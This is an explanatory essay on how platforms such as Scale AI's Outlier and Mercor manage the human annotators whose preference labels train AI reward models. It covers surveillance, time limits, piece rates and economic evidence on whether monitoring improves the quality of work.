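# How algorithmic management of human annotators shapes the feedback used to align AI models

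## Preference labels, reward models and the management of annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers apply it mostly to large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of writing, and at that stage it reproduces harmful or useless text as readily as good text. RLHF then shifts the model toward answers that people prefer. Many of the people who supply these preferences are annotators, whom developers pay, usually through intermediaries, to compare, rate, correct or write model outputs. Software largely manages their work; it assigns and times tasks, scores the answers and often ends the job. If this management changes the annotators' judgments, it can also change the models trained on them.

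### From one comparison to a trained model

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a comparison from a public dataset that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built in 2022. A user asks a chatbot for date ideas, agrees that board games are a great one, and asks for others. The annotator chose a response that kept talking about board games and offered to invent a custom game for the couple over one that suggested different activities, such as dancing, hiking and cooking together.

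That choice is a preference label, a record of which of two responses an annotator judged better. Annotators often give more detail than the label keeps. Nathan Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Training reduced each answer to a binary choice. The label is also purely relative, so one response is marked as better even when both are bad.

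*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the simplest pipeline in four steps. First, an annotator chooses between outputs. If several annotators judged the same outputs, the developer then combines their answers, for example by majority vote. Third, the developer trains a reward model, which gives any response a score that predicts human preference. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often.

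A reward model is usually a language model with a small addition that outputs one number. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one for image generation. Its developers added a single scoring layer to Qwen3.6-27B and trained the resulting model on about 5 million pairwise votes on images from more than 100 generators. The votes came from visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing AI outputs, rather than from managed annotators, but the developers still removed "careless voters" before training.

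The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

In an invented example, A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.0. The exponentials are about 11.0 and 2.7, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 11.0 / 13.7, or about 0.80. Only the gap of 1.4 matters, so scores of 5.4 and 4.0 would give the same probability. Training starts from the recorded choices and adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit those choices as well as possible. The board-game label therefore raises the score of the board-game response and lowers the score of the other.

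According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, that one number reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, as well as the annotator's psychology and culture and the annotation interface.

During reinforcement learning, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process repeats without annotators, so a limited number of labels influences a much larger number of outputs. According to Lambert, labels work best when annotators compare outputs from the current family of models, so developers keep collecting new labels.

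Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on labeled pairs without a reward model, making the chosen response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. It needs the same labels from the same annotators, and a careless choice affects the language model more directly than it would through a reward model.

### The annotator behind the label

The standard mathematics treats every label as the sincere choice of someone who read both responses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, drop that assumption. Let p be the probability that a careful annotator prefers response A. Let η (the Greek letter eta) be the annotator's commitment share, the fraction of items that the annotator judges carefully. On all other items the annotator flips a coin. The probability that the dataset records a preference for A is then:

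ηp + (1 − η)/2

If p stays at 0.80, as in the invented case, and η is 0.6, the recorded probability is 0.48 + 0.20, or 0.68. Of 100 labels on pairs like this one, 60 would be careful judgments, with 48 for A and 12 for B, and 40 would be coin flips, with 20 for each. The dataset would show 68 votes for A and 32 for B, and a developer who knew nothing about η would conclude that opinion is more divided than it is.

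The coin flip is a simplification, and so is the assumption that η is the same for every item. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes of poor labels, and do not assume bad intentions. A tired annotator may well use a shortcut, such as picking the longer response, rather than choose at random. Such errors all lean in the same direction, so collecting more labels does not cancel them out.

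Of the 32 votes for B, 12 are honest judgments by people who differ from the majority and 20 are coin flips, but the record does not distinguish them. Another 20 coin flips are among the votes for A. This is why Liu and colleagues hold that nobody can call a single label mistaken with certainty when people legitimately differ. An annotator who chose B may be among the one in five who prefer it. Platforms that test annotators with hidden questions or against majority opinion need a substitute for a right answer. In this example, a rule that removed every minority vote would discard 12 honest judgments and keep the 20 random votes for A.

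How much a surprising label reveals depends on p. Yeh and colleagues class the board-game label as a plain mistake, which seems right because almost any careful reader would have chosen the other response. Most disputed pairs are less clear. When they examined pairs on which their own annotators disagreed, they traced 28% of the cases to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria (some people want a direct answer, others a follow-up question) and 37% to different thresholds for how serious a flaw is, so few of the disagreements can have been slips. The study examined preference data directly, but its analysis was qualitative and covered only part of one dataset.

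Whether disagreement counts as error depends on what the developer wants the labels for. Coyne distinguishes three purposes. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for, so a label that departs from the developer's view is wrong by definition. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public whose verdict should bind the developer. Checking labels against the developer's answers suits the first purpose. High agreement between annotators is a poor test of the third, since a representative sample should disagree wherever the public does. Coyne finds that developers often explain such design choices only partly or not at all.

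Aggregating labels can also hide how much annotators disagreed. A majority vote turns a 68–32 split and a 99–1 split into the same binary record. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on variation in human labels, cites evidence that training on aggregated labels rewards a model equally for decisive choices whether annotators were divided or nearly unanimous.

### Who manages the annotator

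Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor, score, pay or remove workers. In *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, Gaudio and Nogarede (2025) treat the automation of managerial tasks as its defining feature, however simple or complex the technique. They also include data collection and surveillance, even when no automated decision follows. The practice is common well outside the AI industry. They cite a 2024 survey in which it influenced the work of 42.3% of workers in the European Union. Annotators are unusual among these workers because the software may have no correct answer against which to check their judgments, whereas a warehouse system can check whether a parcel reached the right shelf.

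Developers usually buy labels from a vendor, and annotators usually receive tasks and pay through a platform. Scale AI, a US vendor, operates a platform called Outlier. The privacy group noyb, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers and names Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among Scale's customers. noyb is an opponent of Scale and published these details while announcing five legal complaints about the company's handling of worker data. Scale rejects the allegations, and regulators had not established any wrongdoing as of early November 2026, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

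Each party sees a quite different side of the process. Lambert, a practitioner, gives the best public description of how such a purchase looks to the developer. The developer and vendor first agree on long written instructions covering priorities and awkward cases. Under a fairly small contract, of around $500,000, the vendor might then deliver labels in weekly batches for six weeks. The developer uses the early batches for calibration and throws much of them away. By the fourth or fifth week, it hopes to see the model improve.

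The developer sees the instructions, the labels and, eventually, a better or worse model, but none of these shows how carefully any one annotator worked. Liu and colleagues point out that developers pool labels from many annotators and often mix in AI-generated data, which makes it nearly impossible to trace a change in the model to any one annotator. Economists call this moral hazard, in which the buyer wants careful work but cannot observe it, and the worker has to put in the extra effort that care requires. *How Humans Help LLMs* models only two parties, a company and an annotator, but in practice a vendor and a platform stand between them, with commercial interests of their own.

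The vendor sees the supply of labor. Lambert reports that customers must book high-demand work, such as mathematics or coding, weeks ahead, and compares vendors' scheduling of people to AI laboratories' scheduling of jobs on their computing clusters. The platform sees the worker most closely. In Outlier's case, noyb alleges that this includes large amounts of personal data and biometric identity checks. The annotator sees the instructions, the prompt and the two responses, but not the training, which happens later and elsewhere and also uses thousands of other people's labels. Customers' deadlines could plausibly become time pressure on annotators, but Lambert's account stops at the vendor.

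### Human preference labels in 2026

Human data was a central driver of progress when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but there are now several alternatives. For mathematics and code, developers rely heavily on rewards that a program can check, such as by comparing an answer with a known solution (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a review of eight years of language models, describes how laboratories improve models in a chosen field with unit tests for code, proof checkers for mathematics and signals that an AI agent has completed its task, none of which require an annotator to judge which response is better.

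Open-ended work has no such test, and the main alternative to preference labels there is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria that an AI judge scores one by one and combines into a reward. Rubrics also need people, at least when experts write the criteria. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call rubrics and preferences the two dominant forms of supervision where checkable rewards are missing. They generated legal documents for 30 tasks at three deliberately different levels of quality and asked practicing lawyers to judge them both by pairwise comparison and by rubric. The pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect. The rubric scores reached only 0.150 and took more than twice as long.

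This result strongly favors comparisons, but it has limits. Their lead was much narrower when judgments were measured one at a time, 0.669 against 0.542, which suggests that even an expert's single choice is noisy and that much of the accuracy comes from pooling. The experiment tested evaluation and did not train a model, and Yang and colleagues cite work in which training on rubrics beat preference-trained reward models at following instructions. Much of the lawyers' work was also pro bono, which is very different from paid piecework on a platform.

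*Lecture 7* (Lambert, 2026) estimates that AI feedback, in which a model makes the comparisons, costs less than a cent per prompt, while a human label costs $1 to $10 or more. The lecture describes the balance between human and AI preference data as "mixed": academic studies find that AI labels perform comparably, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage worth guarding. Poor management of annotators can damage only the part of a current model's training that uses human feedback, and nobody outside those laboratories knows how large that part is.

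Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI work they could not reliably judge unaided, for instance by having a second model point out possible flaws. These methods still depend on a person to read and weigh the material and answer honestly, so that person's working conditions can affect the results.

Developers publish very little about any of this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases are the HelpSteer datasets from the chip company Nvidia. Contracts with vendors often forbid release by default. Developers normally keep their labeling instructions private too. OpenAI published a set in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but later took it down. Lambert now hosts a recovered copy. Without such documents, outsiders cannot check whether a trained model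 reflects what the developer asked annotators to reward.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose. The average score for the acquisition of training data was 31%. Anthropic scored 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero, but IBM scored 100%, so disclosure is possible. These scores cover web crawling and licensed text as well as human labor, and only two of the twelve questions deal directly with how annotators work. One covers their instructions and the other covers their pay, location and legal protections, but neither covers how software times, scores or removes annotators.

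Outside researchers have to piece together how management affects preference labels from partial evidence. Workers and companies describe conditions on the platforms, but their accounts rarely include the labels. Experiments on other crowd work, such as tagging images, show how people respond to pay and checks, but those tasks often have right answers, unlike many preference comparisons. Direct measurements on preference data would be the most informative, but they are scarce because the platforms and their customers hold the records that would connect annotators' working conditions to their labels.

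## How platforms assign tasks, monitor work and remove workers

Annotators usually have to prove their identity, pass a test and get a task before they can produce preference labels. Software then records and scores their work, and either the software or a manager can remove them. The evidence on these steps comes mainly from workers, companies' own policies and legal complaints. The controlled experiments on monitoring used other kinds of work.

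### Identity checks and qualification

Platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier recruit so many people that they open accounts automatically. A new worker submits a name, address and phone number, confirms the number through a sign-up link, and provides identity and tax information, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*. Persona, a specialist company, verifies identities for Outlier. Scale's privacy policy allows the two companies to collect selfies, images of government ID and audio or video recordings at sign-up and periodically afterward, as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports. The policy also covers measurements of the worker's face, and Scale may keep verification data for up to two years after the worker's last contact with the platform, according to Popular AI.

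The check determines whether someone can earn money on Outlier. The privacy group noyb alleges that Outlier repeats it without explanation.

Mercor, a US company that sells training data made by professionals, uses an AI to interview applicants. The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people in the data industry for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine (Chinese translation: 凤凰网, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, 2026). One of them, under the pseudonym Katya, turned on her webcam and answered specific questions about her résumé from an AI interviewer called Melvin. She received an offer a few weeks later. To accept it, she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her own computer. Nobody told her whose AI she would be training or what the project was for, which is common in the industry, according to Privacy International's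 *Humans in the AI loop*.

An interview like this may show whether applicants know their field, but it is a much weaker guide to how carefully they will compare their four-hundredth pair of responses. Training may not fill that gap. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says workers largely train themselves, in their own unpaid time. Annotators who aren't paid to study the instructions have a reason to skim them, and those instructions explain what the developer counts as a better response.

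### The task queue

Outlier releases tasks in batches that several workers can see at once, and workers claim a task by clicking on it. When a batch runs out, workers don't know when the next one will come, and they aren't paid for the wait. This description comes from *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026), an Italian account of *Surveillance at Scale*, an October 15, 2026 report by DiPLab, which researches platform labor, and Reversing.Works, which does technical analysis to support trade unions.

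The report also describes an automated system that assigns tasks using data on workers' performance and behavior. The two descriptions are consistent if software chooses who can see a batch and the fastest workers in that group then get the tasks, though Scale has not confirmed this. Outlier advertises work at any time with no minimum hours, but Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied the platform for DiPLab, told Reuters: "You work when the platform wants you to and there are tasks available."

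Mercor's managers play a larger part in distributing work. On Katya's second project, they would announce in a Slack channel that tasks were coming in half an hour. Everyone then rushed to work while a progress bar showing the remaining tasks fell to zero. Workers did not always know how long the work would last. Almost Social's *Tuesday, 10 March 2026* (2026) quotes a passage from Dzieza's feature in which a worker asks this and a colleague replies, "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not." They got no answer, so they swapped tips on staying awake.

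A queue like this probably lowers the commitment share, since people who work until they have to sleep will judge fewer items carefully. It also changes who does the judging. People with young children or daytime jobs will miss many batches, so more of the work will go to people with no other income, who will interrupt dinner to catch a batch. If the two groups have different preferences, the labels will overrepresent the second group, however careful each annotator is. No published study has measured either effect.

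### When annotators may not skip

Annotators may open a task and find that they can't judge it. Until December 2024, contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini models through the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could skip prompts for which they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. The guidance then changed to "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Contractors were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could still skip a prompt if a large part of the material was missing, or if the content was harmful and needed a special consent form, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. One contractor objected that the purpose of skipping had been to pass prompts to someone better qualified.

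Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It added that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. By this account, the ratings were evaluation scores, not preference labels for training a reward model. However, the same rule could also apply to preference labeling, where its effect is easy to infer.

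In an invented batch of 100 pairs, an annotator can judge 70 and does so carefully. As in the earlier example, careful annotators prefer response A 80% of the time. If skipping is allowed, the annotator returns 70 labels, 56 of them for A, and leaves 30 pairs for someone else. If skipping is forbidden and the annotator guesses at random on the rest, the batch contains 100 labels, 71 of them for A (56 + 15). The commitment share has dropped from 1 to 0.7, even though the annotator carefully judged every pair they could. A developer would also see a fuller dataset, with no blanks to show which pairs the annotator couldn't judge.

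Random guessing may do less harm than judging answers by their presentation. An annotator who follows the instruction will look for something familiar, such as tidy formatting or a confident tone. If the wrong answer is better presented in 20 of the 30 unfamiliar pairs, the annotator will mark it as better in those 20. As with other shortcuts, extra labels from people with the same gap in knowledge would not cancel the error.

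Google's defense works if the developer collects separate ratings for style and correctness, since a chemist can reasonably rate the layout of a legal answer. An overall preference label does not separate the two, so "B is better formatted, but I cannot judge the law" is recorded as "B is better." The annotator's note corrects this only if it stays attached to the rating and the developer acts on it.

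### Recording the work

Outlier uses a screen-monitoring tool on certain projects. According to Scale's notice of August 19, 2026, as summarized by Popular AI, the tool captures an image of the screen about once a minute and, in some circumstances, video. The images can include other browser tabs, notifications and personal content. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation, and it can keep video for 90 days. Scale says the tool does not record the webcam, the microphone or keystrokes that do not appear on the screen. Workers can refuse the tool, but then cannot start or continue paid sessions on projects that require it.

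Mercor requires some of its workers to run a program called Insightful. Chris, a television writer whom Dzieza interviewed, said it timed his work to the second and monitored everything he did on the computer. If he stopped typing for several minutes, he got a message asking whether he had been working. Mercor could dock his pay for time the program classed as unproductive.

Typing is a poor measure of effort when the task is to compare two long responses, because careful reading involves little typing and the most conscientious annotators may look idle. Chris turned Insightful off while he read the instructions, which made him look faster. When he ran over the time allowed, he turned it off again and finished the task unpaid. His recorded hours understated how long the tasks took, so a manager who based the next deadline on such records would make it too short.

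Crowdwork platforms have monitored people in similar ways for years. Mangold (2023), in *Data privacy and digital work platforms in global perspective*, examined the privacy statements of German, Chinese and US crowdsourcing platforms and found that the platforms collect large amounts of personal data and that some monitor people in detail.

### The complaints against Scale AI

noyb's complaints of October 27, 2026 concern a further layer of recording on Outlier. Each was filed for an individual worker, one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. Scale has no main establishment in the European Union, so no single authority takes the lead, as Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains. The complaints allege unlawful tracking, unlawful biometric checks and a failure to answer workers' requests for their own data.

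Trackers are pieces of code that report what a visitor does on a website, often to another company. Carrer counts 16 monitoring tools in the DiPLab report, while Reuters, which saw the complaints, put the number at up to 19. A recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic on May 22, 2026 showed connections to trackers associated with companies including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory, which makes software for analyzing how people use a website. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input, with network requests every few seconds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying a whole work session.

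Scale rejected the allegations on October 28 as "unfounded and inaccurate." It said that it discloses its practices and that they require contributors' consent. It said it uses such tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people accurately. It described the screen recorder as a separate tool that contributors activate themselves, and denied selling their personal data or using it to train customers' models. However, Popular AI points out that Scale's screen-monitoring notice explicitly does not rely on consent under European data protection law. Scale instead claims a legitimate business interest.

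No regulator had ruled for either side when these accounts appeared. Scale acknowledges in its own documents the screen captures, the facial measurements and the sharing of personal information with advertising networks for marketing. The keystroke logging is an allegation, supported by technical evidence that regulators can check. The evidence is weakest on whether any of this recording affects how tasks are assigned. Traffic from a worker's browser can show what data leave the computer, but not what Scale's servers do with them. noyb has asked regulators to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, and an answer would be more useful here than a ruling on advertising trackers.

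The DiPLab report rests on 35 interviews, far too few to estimate how often anything happens among more than 900,000 workers. Le Bonniec and Casilli also collected more than 50 internal training documents, which are harder to dismiss than recollections, but the team was looking for evidence it could use in court. *AI Workers' rights litigation* describes a project that would move from interviews to technical analysis and then to strategic lawsuits.

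### Scores and removal

Platforms judge finished work as well as the process of doing it. On Katya's first project, workers further along the chain reviewed her output, and Le Bonniec and Casilli list grading as one of the reasons their platform collected personal data. Workers often do not understand the result. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union-backed report on US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, treats unclear evaluation metrics as one way workers lack control over their jobs.

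Workers can also lose access for reasons other than low scores. On Outlier's monitored projects, automated detection can lead to a suspended account or withheld payment, in severe cases after a single screen capture. Dzieza reports that managers on Mercor threatened to remove people who did not finish quickly enough. Chris sometimes saw a colleague mention on Slack that a difficult task had run over its time limit, and by the next day that person was gone. He could not be certain why, but he concluded that the overrun was the reason and began to hide his own.

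A message that a task takes longer than planned is useful to a developer because it may mean that the instructions are unclear or the comparison is unusually hard. Removing the person who sends it, or appearing to, discourages others from giving honest feedback. Removing slower annotators also keeps those who work fast, whether they are skilled or careless.

Other removals have nothing to do with the quality of the work. Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Wilkins reports in *Short Changed* that companies including Mercor have scrapped thousands of contracts and restarted the work at much lower pay. The threat of dismissal encourages care only if careful workers can expect to keep their jobs. When whole projects end without warning, annotators have more reason to earn what they can while tasks last.

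An appeal could correct some mistakes, but to contest a suspension, a worker has to know what the software recorded and how it interpreted the record. Four Outlier workers asked for copies of their data between December 2025 and May 2026, and according to the complaints, none received an answer. European law gives people some rights over automated decisions, but those rights are hard to use without this information. When appeals fail, the platform also doesn't find out if its rule wrongly removed someone whose honest judgments looked suspicious.

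### The case for checking

Platforms have a serious fraud problem. Outlier pays according to local wage levels, so an account registered in Europe or the United States earns far more than one registered in a poorer country. AlgorithmWatch found a black market in European accounts. Even if a buyer does excellent work, the developer gets a false record of who produced the labels, which defeats any attempt to collect a representative sample or hire people with particular credentials.

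Data companies also sell the assurance that a human did the work. Their staff told Dzieza that keeping out AI-generated material was a constant battle, and the companies cite this as one reason for using tracking software. One retail specialist, who wrote prompts designed to defeat AI models, used AI herself after her time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful, asked two chatbots for help, and had a third make the result sound more human.

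Her case confirms that people cheat in the way the companies fear, but the monitoring did not stop her, and she said the deadline pushed her to do it. The checks also differ in what they can detect. An identity check can expose a borrowed account, and a screen capture might catch an annotator pasting text into a chatbot. An advertising tracker does neither, and a prompt that appears when someone stops typing cannot show whether that person is cheating or reading slowly.

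### Whether monitoring improves work

Even honest annotators may work harder when they know that someone is checking, but the best-known evidence to the contrary is Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld's *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their laboratory game, an agent received 120 points and could pass any number of them to a principal, who received two points for each one passed. Before the agent chose, the principal could either leave the choice free or impose a minimum. A purely selfish agent would pass nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal facing such an agent would always gain by imposing a minimum.

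Imposing a minimum often led agents to pass fewer points. With a minimum of 5, they passed an average of 12.2 points when principals imposed it and 25.1 when they did not. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 17.5 and 23.0. At 20 the difference nearly disappeared, because the minimum forced the least generous agents to give more. Many agents took control as a sign of distrust. They gave more when the experimenters, rather than the principal, set the minimum of 10, which suggests that they resented the principal's decision more than the limit. A platform rule that applies to everyone may therefore offend workers less than a check aimed at one person.

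Later work suggests the effect is weaker. In *Hidden Costs of Control: Four Repetitions and an Extension*, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment with the two lower minimums and 476 participants. They again found hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefit of control. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) ran a similar game in a laboratory and over the internet, and control worked better online, where participants were more anonymous. Annotators work in conditions closer to the online game, so this result favors the platforms' use of control.

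Field evidence is also divided. Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, studied a company that paid its telephone fundraisers more when they reported more pledges. The company called some of the donors back to catch false reports. Across 16 call centers, the researchers varied how much cheating the company appeared to detect. When detection seemed to fall, some employees cheated more, but a substantial share did not change their behavior. Holger Herz and Christian Zihlmann (2021), by contrast, found in an experiment that monitoring reduced remote workers' average performance. A meta-analysis of electronic monitoring by Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022), covering 94 samples and 23,461 people, found no evidence that it improves performance and some evidence that it increases stress.

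The call-center study gives the strongest support for checks on annotators, but only for checks of facts that can be verified directly. The company could telephone a donor and learn whether the pledge was real. A platform can similarly establish whether the person at the keyboard owns the account, but it cannot directly verify whether an annotator weighed two responses carefully before preferring one. It can record minutes, keystrokes and screens, and an annotator can satisfy all of those measures while choosing the longer answer every time. A standard result in economics for jobs like this, from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991), is that strong incentives on the part of a job that an employer can measure draw effort away from the part it cannot.

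Unlike the agents in the laboratory games, Chris could also lose his job, and he responded by working unpaid to protect his recorded speed. Because of this fear, monitoring may well change whatever the software records more on a platform than in a laboratory, without a matching improvement in the quality of judgment. A platform could test this by turning on screen capture for a random half of its annotators, giving both halves some of the same pairs twice, and comparing how often annotators in each half contradict their own earlier answers.

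## How piece rates and time limits affect effort

Platforms usually pay annotators either per task or by the hour with a time limit on each task. Both arrangements can penalize careful reading, in different ways. Many workers have described tight limits and unpaid time, and experiments on other kinds of crowd work show that pay changes effort on some tasks but not on others. There is almost no evidence from preference labeling itself.

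### What a careful comparison costs the annotator

In an invented example, a platform pays $2 for each comparison. Reading both responses properly takes 12 minutes, so a careful annotator completes five an hour and earns $10. An annotator who skims and picks the longer response needs 3 minutes, completes 20 an hour and earns $40.

The shortcut earns an extra $30 an hour, but the platform may notice and close the account. If losing the account would cost $1,500 in future earnings, the shortcut is profitable unless the chance of removal exceeds 2% an hour, since 2% of $1,500 is $30. At 20 comparisons an hour, that is one removal for every thousand shortcuts. If removals are rarer than that, an annotator who cares only about money has no reason to read the responses.

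The threat also depends on how much the account is worth. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). At that average, $1,500 would be roughly 11 days of pay. An annotator who expects the project to close tomorrow might have only $150 to lose, which raises the break-even risk to 20% an hour.

The example assumes that another comparison is always available. If the annotator will get only ten comparisons that day, the shortcut earns no extra money but saves an hour and a half. If many annotators share a limited batch, the faster ones also get more of the tasks.

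Liu and colleagues point out that annotators may choose their commitment share, η, strategically to suit the system that assesses them. When all pairs are alike, as in the example, the annotator earns most by taking the shortcut on every pair if fewer than one shortcut in a thousand leads to removal, and on none if more do. Real pairs differ in length, and a 3-minute shortcut saves one minute on a pair that takes 4 minutes to read but 27 minutes on a pair that takes half an hour. Annotators on a piece rate therefore have most reason to take the shortcut on long and difficult pairs, which are probably the ones where the developer most needs a careful judgment. A single η for each annotator does not show whether shortcuts are concentrated on those pairs.

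Hourly pay removes the reward for extreme speed, because an hour of 3-minute comparisons earns the same as an hour of 12-minute ones. A time limit brings back some of the pressure to rush. Suppose a platform pays $20 an hour but covers at most 15 minutes per comparison, and careful reading takes 20. An annotator who finishes reading gets $5 for 20 minutes, or $15 an hour, while one who stops at 15 minutes keeps the full $20 rate but leaves a quarter of the reading undone. If the task expires at 15 minutes without pay, the careful annotator earns nothing for it.

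A time limit does little harm when annotators compare short pairs of responses but cuts them off on long ones, whereas a piece rate encourages them to work fast on every pair. A platform that pays by the hour but also ranks annotators by speed has both problems.

### Paying for the part of the job that can be measured

The economic theory behind these examples comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which examines how an employer should pay for a job when it can measure only part of the work. In one illustration, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not cover.

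In their model, the worker divides effort between the two parts, and the employer pays a fixed sum plus a rate, α, for each unit of measured performance. When the worker puts some effort into both parts, and apart from an adjustment for risk that shrinks the rate without changing its sign, the best rate is:

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured effort, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ comes from the worker's cost of effort. It is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort.

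A platform measures how many comparisons annotators complete, but not how much care they take. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an extra unit of speed is worth $2 to the developer and an extra unit of care is worth $3. If each extra unit of speed reduces care by 0.8 units, the best rate for speed is $2 − $2.40, or −$0.40. The developer would do better to pay nothing extra for speed, and ideally would penalize it. If each extra unit of speed reduces care by only 0.2 units, the best rate is $1.40, and a piece rate makes sense. In this theory, the case for a piece rate therefore depends on how much care it displaces, which nobody has published for preference labels.

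Holmstrom and Milgrom also model a home-repair contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. If the contractor can move effort freely between the two, any bonus for punctuality leads the contractor to put all effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is then best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

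This proof relies on the worker being willing to do some work without extra pay for it, which is plausible for a craftsman with some pride in the job but less certain for a remote annotator on a project that may end next week. One Outlier worker described the job to AlgorithmWatch as "just a desperate way to get some money when you're unemployed." If such a worker is also careless under hourly pay, the developer still gets random labels, and they take longer to arrive.

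The theory also gives a reason for the platforms' approach. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that people who work at home should depend more on performance pay, because the employer cannot easily keep them from doing other things. They treat restrictions on those other activities as a substitute for incentives, and screen recorders and idle alerts work roughly as such restrictions. The theory therefore gives a reason to use performance pay for annotators, who work at home, and a reason to avoid it, because the quality of their work is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that piece rates were relatively rare in manufacturing, and that firms that used them often monitored quality carefully as well.

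### Experiments on pay and quality

The best-known early experiment on crowd work, by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009), used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers put sets of traffic-camera images in chronological order for different rates of pay. Those on higher rates completed more sets but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, which may explain why the extra money did not motivate them to do it better. In a second experiment, which used word puzzles, paying for each finished puzzle produced better work at lower cost than an equivalent piece rate for each word found.

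Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen (2011) compared 14 incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk, and most made little difference. Four of the schemes offered money for good performance, but only $0.03 on top of a base payment of $0.30.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) showed why such results had disagreed. The researchers paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers a base of $0.50 to proofread an article with 20 inserted typos. Some workers received nothing more, some received an extra $1 unconditionally, and some received an extra $1 only if they found at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found. Both kinds of extra payment raised the average number of typos found by 1.3. The conditional bonus was cheaper, costing about $0.97 per worker including the base, compared with $1.50 for the unconditional one.

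The researchers also told half of the workers that finding a single typo would guarantee the base payment. Among workers with no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer typos than those without it. Apparently the others had worked harder because they feared that the buyer would reject their work and they would lose the payment and some of their reputation on the site. The removal risk in the $2 example works the same way, and this result is good evidence that such fears can raise effort. But the workers presumably believed that the buyer could recognize poor proofreading, whereas an annotator has less reason to expect anyone to recognize a careless preference.

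In another experiment, Ho and colleagues varied the bonus. A bonus of $0.05 had little or no effect, but each additional dollar led workers to find 1.4 more typos on average. This probably explains the weak results of Shaw, Horton and Chen. When workers had to match 100% of what others found, the bonus no longer produced a significant improvement, perhaps because some gave up. Annotators may also give up when a time limit looks impossible.

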